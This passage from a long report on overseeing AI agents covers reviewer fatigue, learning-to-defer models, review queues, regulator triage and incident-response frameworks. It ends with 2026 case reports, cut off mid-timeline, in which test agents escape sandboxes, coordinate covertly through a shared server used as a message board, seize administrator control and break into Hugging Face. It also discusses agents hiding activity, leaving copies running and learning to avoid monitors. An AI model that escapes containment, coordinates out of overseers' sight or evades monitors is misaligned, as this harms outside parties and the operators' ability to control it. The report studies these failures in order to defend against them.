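Fatigue alone does not make escalating everything a bad policy. If the risk scores were random, each extra escalation would still have at least a 20% chance of catching a dangerous action, and the reviewer would on average catch the largest number of dangerous actions by seeing every action. Escalating less helps only if the scores can identify actions that are safer than average. This is a problem for the agency because its double-counting of wages produces refusals with high confidence scores.

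Assuming that a fresh reviewer is perfect also makes the results too optimistic, as Turan acknowledges. Even early in a session, Anthropic's paid testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands. Suppose a fresh reviewer caught 60% of dangerous actions, and fatigue reduced that share by the same proportion as in Turan's simulation. With a capacity of 25, the best escalation rate would still be 64%, because it depends on how quickly reviewers tire and not on how accurate they are when fresh. But 65% of dangerous actions would get through instead of 42%.

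### Learning when to defer to a person

Turan's rule uses the same threshold all day. A better rule might refer fewer cases as the reviewer gets tired. In machine learning, "learning to defer" means training a system to choose between deciding a case itself and passing it to a person. Most of these methods assume that the person is equally accurate all day.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. The simulated person's accuracy rises to a peak during a short warm-up, then declines along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. In one example, it starts at 90%, rises to 100% and falls to 70%. Only cases that are sent to the person cause fatigue, and the person recovers overnight but not during a session.

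The FALCON system classifies a series of images. For each one, it uses the image and the number of cases the person has already handled to decide whether it or the person should answer. Training rewards it for correct answers and penalises it for giving the person more or less than an agreed share of the work. It can learn to give a hard image to the person while they are fresh and to classify a similar one itself later in the day.

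FALCON did better than four earlier methods on all four sets of images, but its advantage depended on how fast the simulated person tired. On a test with 100 kinds of object, accuracy was averaged over every way of dividing the work between person and AI. When the person hardly tired, FALCON scored 79.6% and the best other method scored 78.8%. When the person tired rapidly, the scores were 72.4% and 67.4%. The systems were trained on the same fatigue pattern they faced in the test, so an agency would first have to find out which pattern its staff follow.

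Zhang and colleagues also tried a curve from a study of radiologists, whose detection rate in mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again beat the other methods. But the person in this test was still simulated, and the images showed colon tissue instead of breasts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried the system with real people, and that their model ignores how a difficult case should tire someone more than an easy one.

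The radiologists tired much more slowly than Turan's reviewer, losing 0.12 percentage points per case instead of 2. At that rate, if an agency reviewer already has 100 claims a day, adding one at a random time slightly reduces the chance of catching an error in each of about 50 later claims. The expected number of extra missed errors is about 6% of the average claim's chance of containing an error ($50 \times 0.0012$). The reviewer has roughly a 70% chance of catching an error in the added claim. The extra review is therefore worthwhile unless the added claim is less than about a tenth as likely as an average one to be wrong. With Turan's steeper decline, far fewer extra reviews would be worthwhile.

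How well a system selects cases for human review can matter more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To bring both up to 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. For an agency with 100,000 decisions a year, that gap would mean 9,600 more reviews. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison in which sending selected cases to people detected about 15% more covert misbehaviour than having people check everything, at the same rate of false alarms. The paper warns that this gain comes from one comparison at one setting.

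*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the number of cases exceeds it, the organisation must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add staff. This avoids a weakness of selective referral, where lowering the escalation rate keeps reviewers fresh by letting more of the agent's decisions through unchecked.

### Queues and returning mistakes

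A reviewer with a growing queue may hurry even when they aren't tired. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that checks AI drafts. If the team spends time $t$ on a draft, the chance that it still contains an undetected error is:

$$p(t) = p_\infty + (p_0 - p_\infty)e^{-\kappa t}$$

Here $p_0$ is the chance of an error before review, $p_\infty$ is the part that no amount of review would remove, and $\kappa$ measures the reviewer's skill. Each extra minute of review reduces the chance of an error by less than the one before. Some undetected errors later lead to complaints or corrections, which take up the same team's time.

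For one reviewer and claims that arrive at random, the average wait before someone starts on a claim is:

$$W = \frac{\lambda\, E[T^2]}{2(1 - \lambda E[T])}$$

In this formula, $\lambda$ is the arrival rate and $T$ is the total staff time a claim needs, including any later correction. The wait depends on the average of $T^2$, so a few very long cases can cause long delays even if the average case is quick.

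Suppose a claim arrives every 25 minutes on average. A caseworker working alone takes 20 minutes on average to decide it, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The agent can draft the decision instantly, but 10% of its drafts are wrong. Five minutes of review reduces the error rate to 5.5%, and ten minutes reduces it to 3.25%. Each error that gets through takes four hours to correct later.

| | Average staff time per claim | Average wait |
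|---|---|---|
| Caseworker decides alone | 20 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Agent drafts, 5-minute review | 18.2 minutes | about 4 hours |
| Agent drafts, 10-minute review | 17.8 minutes | about 2.5 hours |

The agent saves staff time on the average claim, yet claimants wait much longer. A manager who measured only average staff time would conclude that the agent had helped. Bartolucci and Vivo call this difference the variance wedge. It doesn't always occur, because an agent that saves enough time can shorten the queue despite some long corrections, especially if the staff were nearly overloaded before.

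They also show that a rational reviewer checks less when the queue is long. Each minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so the reviewer lets more medium-risk drafts through and spends less time on the risky ones. In the example, cutting the review from ten minutes to five would make the queue longer, because more errors would come back. But hurrying would immediately help a reviewer meet an hourly claims target, and that reviewer might never see the complaints about the errors.

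When claimants don't challenge wrong refusals, the queue is shorter, but they are worse off than if the errors were corrected. If half of the people wrongly refused give up without complaining, the agency saves the time it would have spent on their corrections. This would count as an improvement in a model optimised only for short waits, so the agency has to count the harm separately.

A long wait can also defeat oversight completely. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) treats cases referred to people as a queue served by several staff, and compares the wait with the time in which an action can still be reversed. If a payment becomes final after two hours and the average wait is four, many reviews will come too late, however careful the reviewers are.

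### Language models as simulated reviewers

Turan's fatigue model uses a formula to represent the reviewer. Researchers can also ask a language model to play the reviewer and see how it decides particular cases. Turan did this to test whether people would agree about which actions were risky, using a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance officer as personas. Agreement among the personas was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic persona called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe.

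These personas were told to differ, so their disagreement is unsurprising and can't show how much a real team would disagree. But Turan's results depend on whose labels count as correct, since a majority of the personas agreed with Turan's own label for only 74% of the actions. The personas were not used to produce the fatigue curve.

*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives language models personas with a stated gender, race, age and education, and asks them to rate an AI assistant's answers. Like real volunteers, some of these personas may decline to answer. In the simulations of *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), AI agents can report one another for misconduct. Language models help process the reports, and sanctioned agents miss the following rounds. A researcher can run thousands of such cases overnight, which human judges could not do.

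The usual defence of a simulated reviewer is that it agrees with human reviewers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) questions whether language models can stand in for human judgement at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that agreement means little if the human answers were poor. Some people answer questions on which they have no real opinion, or change their answer when the wording changes. A language model can match those answers closely without showing what careful people would think.

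Agreement can also mislead the agency when reviewers rarely reject a decision. If they approve 99% of the agent's decisions, a language model that approves everything will agree with them 99% of the time and catch no errors. The agency should compare the model with the reviewers on claims that contain errors. It also needs to check whether both miss the same types of error, because the model could catch the same share of errors as the reviewers but miss different types.

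Fatigue is especially hard to simulate this way, because a language model that sees each claim separately is not affected by the claims that came before. The researcher could tell the model that it has already checked 80 claims, but it would then be acting out tiredness, and its performance might decline quite differently from a person's.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes supplementing human judgements with a language model that judges every case, while people judge a sample. The researcher then uses the sample to correct the result, and can calculate how many human judgements the study needs. Suppose a simulated reviewer misses 20% of 10,000 planted errors. On a random sample of 500 of those errors, it misses 22% and real reviewers miss 35%. A simple correction adds the 13-point difference to the 20%, giving an estimated human miss rate of 33%. Kim recommends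 using more human judgements for the kinds of case where the language model predicts them badly. For the agency, those would probably include unusual payroll records.

### A regulator that can handle half its reports

Regulators have limited attention too. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, simulate an authority that receives reports of risks and incidents. The reports come from three kinds of source, including the wider community and experts, at average rates of 25, 12 and 5 a month. They arrive at random, following a Poisson process, so some months are busier than others.

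Each report requires a certain amount of work and has a potential damage score that depends partly on its source. The authority first observes incoming reports for a while. Cebrian and colleagues then set its capacity at half the average monthly workload, which they compare to the backlogs at Europe's data protection regulators.

They tested four policies, with 100 runs each:

| Policy | Mean potential damage of the reports handled |
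|---|---|
| Highest priority first | 559 |
| Diversity: high priority, balanced across types of risk | 458 |
| Random choice | 205 |
| First come, first served | 181 |

The order of the results follows mostly from the set-up. An authority that chooses serious reports will handle more of them than one that chooses at random, as long as it can tell which reports are serious. The simulation gives the authority that information. A real regulator would have to read a report before knowing how serious it was, and would sometimes be wrong.

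The gap between the two means is also a poor guide to how much harm priority order prevents. With capacity for half the work, random choice would deal with roughly half of the total potential damage, so no policy could do more than about twice as well on the same stream of reports. Yet the mean for priority order is 2.7 times the mean for random choice, so priority order must be handling fewer, more demanding reports or receiving a different mix of reports. The total damage left unhandled would be more useful to a regulator than the mean damage per handled report.

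The mix of reports can change because the simulation has a feedback loop, in which sources send more reports when the authority pays attention to them and fewer when it ignores them. Suppose the community sends 25 reports a month and experts send 5. If neglect reduces the community's reports by 5% a month and attention increases the experts' by 5%, then after a year the community sends about 13.5 a month and experts send about 9. The authority would see the experts' share of reports grow and might conclude that its priorities had been right, although the risks had not changed.

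This is the most interesting part of the study, because the harm from neglect would not appear in the authority's own statistics. Priority order does best on the reports in the table but can lead people who notice widespread, less dramatic problems to stop reporting them. The diversity policy has a lower potential damage score but covers more types of risk. The feedback is also an assumption, though, since some people complain more when nobody answers, or go to a newspaper, and experts may have a professional duty to report whatever the response.

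Cebrian and colleagues also tested the policies on real data, including 152,296 ChatGPT conversations identified as risky from a collection of more than a million. They regard the results as support for the simulation. The conversations provide a realistic mix of content, but nobody chose to send them to an authority or stopped sending them after being ignored. The data can therefore be used to test how a policy sorts a given set of cases, but not whether neglect changes which cases are sent later.

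The benefits agency's response team faces this problem on a smaller scale. If it always deals first with complaints from lawyers and charities, claimants who write for themselves may give up. Complaints would then fall, weakening the team's main warning of new faults.

### What would validate a simulation

Varying a simulation's inputs can't show whether any of them are realistic. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which simulates a review system for AI output, calls its limit on human capacity an uncalibrated hypothesis and runs the model over assumed ranges. In Besanson's simulation, a purchasing agent made no prohibited purchases when its safety checks recognised every one, but some got through when the checks were less reliable. Besanson presents this as a test of the mechanism, and it isn't a forecast for a real purchasing department.

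To test a fatigue model, the agency could plant errors at random points in reviewers' shifts and compare early miss rates with late ones. It would need fewer than ten planted errors at each end of the shift to detect a fall in detection from 100% to 20%, as in Turan's model. For an 80% chance of finding the radiologists' smaller decline, from 78% to 66%, it would need about 220 planted errors early in shifts and another 220 late. An agency that plants 100 errors a year could soon reject the steepest curves, but it might take years to distinguish a gentle decline from no decline.

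Fitting a curve would not test the main prediction. To do that, the agency could randomly assign days to escalation rates of 40%, 70% or 100%. The planted errors would have to go through the normal referral rule, so that some never reached a reviewer. If the total share of errors that got through was lowest at 70%, Turan's pattern would have support from real work. The agency should include breaks and ordinary interruptions, because a reviewer who recovers over lunch might not show the pattern.

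*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests replaying near-misses as well as inventing errors. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, and a simulation that takes its miss rates from those studies has the same weakness. Replaying near-misses would help because the agent really made those mistakes, although the replays would include only mistakes that somebody caught.

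Queue models need less guesswork, since the agency's software can record when claims arrive, how long reviews take and which claims come back. The modeller could fit the model to data from March and predict the waits in April, when a new rule increases referrals. The regulator's feedback loop is harder to test because it depends on people who may stop reporting. An authority could send prompt, detailed replies to a random half of its reporters, then compare how often the two halves report again over the next year. Without random selection, it couldn't tell whether the replies had encouraged people to report or had gone to those who would have kept reporting anyway.

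The Halden study is a good model for all of these tests because the analysts had to make their predictions without seeing the crews' results. Its design also allows for different kinds of success. A fatigue model might rank the escalation rates correctly even if its miss rates were wrong.

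## Incident-response plans, exercises and the time available to act

The agency's event tree uses one invented number, a 25% chance of a late response, to cover everything that happens after a reviewer misses an error. Incident response is the detection, containment, investigation, recovery and reporting that follow a failure. A written plan assigns each of these jobs to somebody and gives them the authority to do it. The plan also lets a risk modeller replace the 25% with measurements of how long each step takes.

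### The race between response and harm

Containment works if the response team finishes before the harm happens:

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{stop}} < T_{\text{harm}}$$

All four times vary from one failure to the next. The easiest way to model them is with exponential distributions, which assume that an event is equally likely to happen in the next minute however long people have already waited for it. If the mean time to harm is $H$ and a stage takes $m$ on average, the stage finishes before the harm with probability $H/(H+m)$. Since the time already spent makes no difference, the race starts afresh at each stage, and the probabilities multiply:

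$$P(\text{contained}) = \frac{H}{H+m_{\text{detect}}} \times \frac{H}{H+m_{\text{decide}}} \times \frac{H}{H+m_{\text{stop}}}$$

Suppose a coding agent at an AI company makes a harmful change. Staff take 20 minutes on average to detect it, 10 to decide what to do and 1 to stop the agent. If the harm takes an hour on average to occur, they contain it in time in about 63% of cases ($0.75 \times 0.86 \times 0.98$). If it takes six minutes on average, they succeed in about 7%.

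In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order, so the system shortens only the last stage of the response. The table compares this system with other improvements, treating 35 seconds as the average.

| Response | Contained if harm takes 60 minutes on average | If it takes 6 minutes |
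|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes to detect, 10 to decide, 1 to stop | 63% | 7% |
| Stopping takes 35 seconds | 64% | 8% |
| Detection takes 10 minutes | 72% | 12% |
| The alarm stops the agent automatically, with no decision | 74% | 20% |
| Automatic stop, and detection takes 2 minutes | 95% | 64% |

The company has a better than even chance against the fastest failures only with the arrangement in the last row, where a monitor can stop the agent by itself. Such a monitor will sometimes stop the agent when nothing is wrong.

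The exponential assumption matters more for slow harm than for fast harm. With a mean of 60 minutes, it implies that 15% of failures cause harm within ten minutes. If harm always arrived at exactly 60 minutes, the team in the first row would succeed about 90% of the time instead of 63%. If it always arrived at exactly 6 minutes, the team would succeed 5% of the time instead of 7%. The formula also treats the times as independent. They won't be if the agent hides what it is doing, since the failures that take longest to detect may then be the most harmful.

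A halt can also fail altogether. If the agent has left a copy of itself running elsewhere, stopping the original doesn't contain the incident, however quickly it happens. A modeller can account for this by multiplying the result by the probability that the halt works at all. If it works nine times in ten, 63% falls to 57%. This probability would matter most in a loss of control. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) argue that comprehensive emergency protocols could help limit the damage from such failures, which could disrupt essential services far beyond one organisation.

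Suppose a household wrongly refused benefits can manage for 20 days on average before it suffers serious harm, and the benefits agency's response team takes 4 days to notice the problem, 1 to decide what to do and 1 to stop the agent and pay. The formula gives a 24% chance of a late response, close to the 25% in the event tree. Noticing in 2 days would reduce it to about 18%, and the 20 errors a year that get past review would cause 3.5 serious harms instead of 4.9. If the team still took 4 days to notice but could stop the agent and pay instantly, there would be 4.1. The managers can now compare the cost of a better complaints monitor with the cost of faster payments, which they couldn't do with the event tree's 25% alone.

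### Decisions to make in advance

A plan can shorten the middle stage with almost no extra resources. The FedScoop opinion article *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* describes a security team that has detected an intruder using stolen credentials, but the intruder is still inside. The analyst doesn't know who can approve disabling the account, and the manager responsible for the service wants to know what disabling it would disrupt. The warning to a federal partner lacks the technical evidence the partner needs.

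Saul (2026), who runs Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, advises organisations to settle such questions before an incident. They should list the accounts and keys that an AI system uses, map its data, and write down how it fails. They should also draw up a decision tree showing what they can isolate without breaking the service and the consequences of doing nothing. Saul thinks teams respond well because they did the dull work earlier, not because their people are faster.

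The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave similar advice on 30 November 2026, in an alert about attackers who use AI agents to break into government networks. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA wants organisations to name the people authorised to contain an attack and to practise their response plans. The article also quotes an executive of Elastic, a company that sells security software, whose research found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. Using a credential isn't yet harm, but if harm did come after eight minutes on average, a team with stages of 20, 10 and 1 minutes would contain about 11% of attacks.

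Naming one senior person to decide whether to stop the agent can delay the decision if that person is asleep. If the decision takes an hour instead of 10 minutes, the chance of containing the hour-long failure falls from 63% to 37%. A sensible rule would let any of several people on each shift stop the agent, but require a senior manager to restart it, because a mistaken restart may repeat the incident while a mistaken halt loses some work.

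### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published voluntary guidance on incidents that AI agents cause during training and testing. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes it as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments, published after a summer in which several companies' agents escaped theirs. The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI because an executive order tells them to, according to ExecutiveGov.

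NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a *control incident* as an event in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures for limiting the task or ensuring human oversight. A *control near-miss* is an event that only risked becoming a control incident, provided the risk was reasonably foreseeable or imminent. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network. A control incident need not involve hacking, as when an agent makes payments without permission.

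The word "uninstructed" narrows the definition. If an attacker hides commands in a document that the agent reads, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, and the event isn't primarily a control incident. That distinction is useful for finding causes afterwards but little help in the first ten minutes, when the response team can't tell whether there is an attacker and has to stop the agent either way.

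The definition would also exclude the benefits agency's main problem. An agent that counts wages twice does its job badly, but it stays within its assigned task and doesn't get around any control. An agency that adopted the definition unchanged could therefore wrongly refuse a thousand claims without recording a control incident. If the agent learned to skip a compulsory earnings check, that would probably count as one.

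The ten practices fall into five stages. The examples for the last four come from a summary in the National Law Review.

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Organisational readiness | Give the agent only the access its task needs; score the severity of incidents; run drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Checking and protecting the monitors | Watch the model, its software, the host computer and the network; keep logs out of the agent's reach |
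| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutting down unwanted activity | Save the model and its logs; stop the affected agent automatically and pause similar ones |
| Recover | 7. Verified containment before a restart | Rebuild from a clean copy; replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised; share timelines and transcripts |

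Several of these correspond to terms in the response-time formula. Better monitoring shortens detection. Severity scores and a written response policy for particular scenarios shorten the decision, and a ready-made way to block or terminate the agent shortens the last stage. Limiting the agent's access increases the other side of the inequality, the time to harm, because the agent needs longer to reach anything important. The agencies want blocking to be rapid but don't set a time limit, so a company has to estimate its own time to harm to know whether it is fast enough.

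Drawing on experience with agents that look for gaps, the agencies tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in security settings. They recommend planting "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches something outside its limits, and treating the output of a monitored model as a possible attack on the monitor. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that the shutdown policy should cover monitors that fail or show signs of tampering. This addresses an obvious omission, since a company whose monitor is down doesn't know how long detection will take.

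The agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to restrain other AI systems. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers do almost that, because the agents generate far more data than people can read. For investigations, the agencies recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check them. Two models from the same family may well miss the same errors.

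If an incident happens while a model is still in training, the developer's correction becomes part of what the model learns, a problem that ordinary software doesn't have. Penalising the model for every act the monitor catches might teach it to avoid the monitor. The agencies therefore ask for recovery procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect next time. How to do that is largely an open research question.

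Johnson says the agencies want executives more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. This is sensible for restarts, but it would slow pauses unless staff can stop the agent first and tell the executive afterwards. The agencies recommend that an affected agent be shut down automatically, which suggests that they have this order in mind.

The practices are voluntary, but the National Law Review predicts that lawyers will use them as a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires.

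### Three other frameworks

The October practices build on SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to cybersecurity incidents. NIST finalised the current version, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, in April 2025. According to Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, the guide used to help organisations set up a response team as a new function. The 2025 version makes response part of the whole security strategy. NIST (2025) says that all six functions of its Cybersecurity Framework, including governing and protecting systems, have a role in incident response. In terms of the formula, a decision about access rights made a year before an incident can matter as much as anything the team does during it.

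The older guide suits AI incidents best when they are attacks. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, argues that frameworks such as SP 800-61 don't deal adequately with decisions whose reasons nobody can see, or with abnormal behaviour that nobody can control. An organisation that can't tell how far a fault extends may have to shut down everything. The institute assumes that incidents are inevitable, and judges a system by its observability (whether people can see what it is doing) and its controllability (whether they can contain it). It offers this approach as a set of perspectives for policymakers and organisations that run AI systems, not as a list of best practices.

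Observability could shorten the agency's decision time as well as its detection time. The agent handles about 400 claims each working day. Suppose 2% of them use records from the payroll company that changed its layout. A full halt sends all 400 to the staff, so managers will want strong evidence before they order one. If the agency can see which claims depend on the new layout, it can hold about eight a day and let the rest proceed. A manager could reasonably order that after two odd complaints.

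The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026) follows SP 800-61 more closely and adds playbooks for AI. It separates the responsibilities of an AI system's provider from those of its consumer, the organisation that uses it. This distinction matters because neither can respond alone. The agency can stop its letters but needs the supplier to repair the model, and the supplier may not know that anyone has received a wrong letter. If the agency has to ring the supplier's general helpline to halt the agent, the time it spends waiting for an answer belongs in the formula.

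Of the four, the October practices are the most specific about agents that get around controls, and the Japanese approach comes closest to addressing the agency's own problem, a system that fails without breaking any rule. The agency would want to have the Coalition's division of duties at hand when signing the contract. None of this is evidence that having a plan helps an organisation contain more failures, because showing that would require timing the response.

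### What exercises can measure

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an imaginary emergency. CISA held its first on AI in 2024, at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. SecurityWeek reports that more than 50 AI experts from government and industry took part. The scenario was a cybersecurity incident that disrupted an AI system and required intervention. The aims were to find ways to share information about such incidents, assess the participants' response procedures and identify what needed improvement.

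In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, runs a shorter exercise, a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system that goes wrong in a high-stakes setting. An hour-long exercise can reveal that two departments each thought the other could switch the system off, but it is too short to show how participants would behave several days into an emergency.

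Both exercises produce the kinds of findings STECA and STPA look for, such as a missing power or a late warning. A risk model would also need timings, but published timings from exercises on AI failures are hard to find. The FedScoop article recommends recording how long each decision took, whether containment stopped the intruder and how the response affected the service. It also recommends that participants agree beforehand on what counts as success, since one team may count an alert, and so time only the first stage, while another requires containment.

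A tabletop exercise usually doesn't measure how long people take to notice a problem, because the facilitator begins by announcing one. If nobody actually halts a system, the exercise doesn't measure how long that takes either, and times only the decision. A real decision would probably take longer, because participants in an exercise have cleared their diaries, know it is a drill and won't have to justify an unnecessary halt to a minister.

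Few organisations run enough exercises to estimate average response times well. If the AI company times five drills and the decision takes 10 minutes on average, the 95% interval for the true mean runs from about 5 to 31 minutes, assuming the times are exponentially distributed. If the other stages average 20 minutes and 1 minute, and harm occurs after an hour on average, the chance of containment could be anywhere from 49% to 68%. Five drills can still reveal a serious delay, such as a decision that takes three hours.

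The agency could simulate a real incident more closely with an unannounced test. Someone outside the response team would feed the agent fifty invented claims in the new payroll layout, hold back the letters, and send the complaints line a few messages at a time from the invented claimants, at a realistic rate. The test would measure the time from the first wrong refusal until the team had halted the agent and issued test payments. Running it on a Friday evening in December would be hard on staff but informative. Staff should know that such tests happen, but not when.

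Even this test covers only a fault that somebody thought of. A team that has practised with double-counted wages will spot them faster, so its time on that fault will underestimate how long it would take to spot an unfamiliar one. The replay that the October practices recommend before a restart has the same limit, because it shows only that the controls would now catch the last incident.

### Victims outside the company

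The October practices are written for developers whose agents misbehave. In a TechRadar opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that about half of the incidents developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. None of those outside parties was training or testing an agent at the time, so the practices weren't written for them.

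The article also argues that the definition leaves out a danger that ordinary businesses face, because it treats hijacked agents as instructed. It further objects that the monitoring covers the model, its software, the host and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts on other people's systems. Those systems keep their own logs, which the agent doesn't write. But businesses typically delete logs after 90 days, and in the cases the article cites, detection, confirmation or notification took between 72 days and about four months, so a victim could delete its own evidence of a break-in before learning of it.

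The complaint about neglect is only partly fair. Under practice 8, developers should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including third parties that weren't its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders. Practice 2 includes a channel for outsiders to report problems. The guidance lacks advice for the victims themselves, but the article provides some. It recommends giving every agent its own short-lived credentials, watching for unusual behaviour in the system the agent acts on, keeping logs for longer, and checking the agent's account of events. The benefits agency, for example, could check that account against the earnings database's own log, which would show which records the agent read.

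An outside victim may learn of an incident only after the developer detects it and makes contact. This strongly supports the article's advice to write notification terms into contracts, though a contract can't help a company that has never dealt with the developer. The three agencies don't appear to have answered the criticism publicly.

### Duties to report

Developers and users of AI systems also have legal duties to report incidents, but reporting an incident is different from responding to it. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by an industry body, describes reporting as formally notifying an authority after the event, so that the authority knows what is happening in the industry, and response as containing the incident while it lasts. The Forum warns governments not to assume that a duty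 to report gives anyone the ability to respond.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's provider | Without undue delay; the voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (once those rules apply) | The system's provider | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
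| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours |

Each law sets its own threshold for what counts as an incident. California's "critical safety incidents" include deaths or injuries from a loss of control, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting or deceiving anyone might not qualify. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a run of wrong refusals could count even if nobody was physically harmed. The Vanguard USA mentions a US Senate bill that would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents.

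These deadlines generally run from when the company learns of the incident or establishes that it happened. A developer that overlooks an incident for ten weeks, then reports it within two weeks of discovering it, still meets a 15-day deadline. The laws therefore give companies no direct incentive to detect incidents faster, although detection was the longest stage in the examples above. Companies that monitor less will also find fewer incidents that they have to report.

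The Forum also advises against deadlines too short for a thorough analysis. Its members are the companies that would have to meet those deadlines, but the concern is reasonable because a report written on the second day may identify the wrong cause. The AI Act addresses this for high-risk systems by letting a provider submit an incomplete report first and a full one later.

An incident report usually comes too late to help the first people harmed, but it can protect others if the authority passes on the warning. Suppose a second benefits agency uses the same agent, and the same payroll company changes its layout there a month later. A warning from a report filed on day 15 would reach that agency before it sent its first wrong letter, reducing its detection time to zero. For this to happen, someone must read the report and know who else uses the agent. The simulated regulator, which has capacity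 for only half its reports, might never read it.

### NIST's plans

NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere attended, according to *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's 2 November bulletin announcing the workshop report. In the opening presentation, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) traced the work to the White House's AI Action Plan, which calls for AI to become part of existing incident-response practice to minimise the damage failures do to critical services.

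Participants described several ways in which ordinary incident response fails with AI agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Conventional monitoring may miss a change in a model's behaviour. Isolating one computer may not contain an agent that has access to many connected services, so responders may have to withdraw its permissions everywhere. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce the incident, because the model can respond differently the next time. This weakens the replay test, since one clean replay may only mean that the agent behaved better on that run.

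MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* also reports the participants' warning that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, as in the six-minute column of the table. Participants also noted that responders need logs of prompts, outputs and tool use, but that these logs may contain sensitive information. At the agency, they would contain claimants' earnings and family circumstances. Keeping them for longer would help an investigation but make any leak worse.

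NIST intends to set up a standing group of interested organisations, which could run tabletop exercises, and to examine how its guidance on logs should change. It also plans to revise SP 800-61. Part A of the revision would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. The agency's wrong refusals belong in Part B, but NIST has so far described that part only as a possibility. The road map has no deadlines.

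## Case reports from the AI incidents of 2026

Exercises have so far produced few timings that a risk model could use, but real incidents in 2026 produced more. That year, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acted on outside systems without permission, mostly during tests. The companies and their victims have since published dates for many of the failures, alerts and responses.

### Three warnings before the Hugging Face attack

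In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent ran without the safeguards of a released product, in a sandbox with no direct internet access. Agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The timeline in OpenAI's technical report on the incident starts months earlier.

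Agents in different sandboxes could reach the same internal server, which supplied software packages. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. More notes followed, and the server became a message board. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the attack:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and instances of forbidden internet access.
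- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had made the server unavailable, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and tightened its restrictions. Tests resumed on 7 July.

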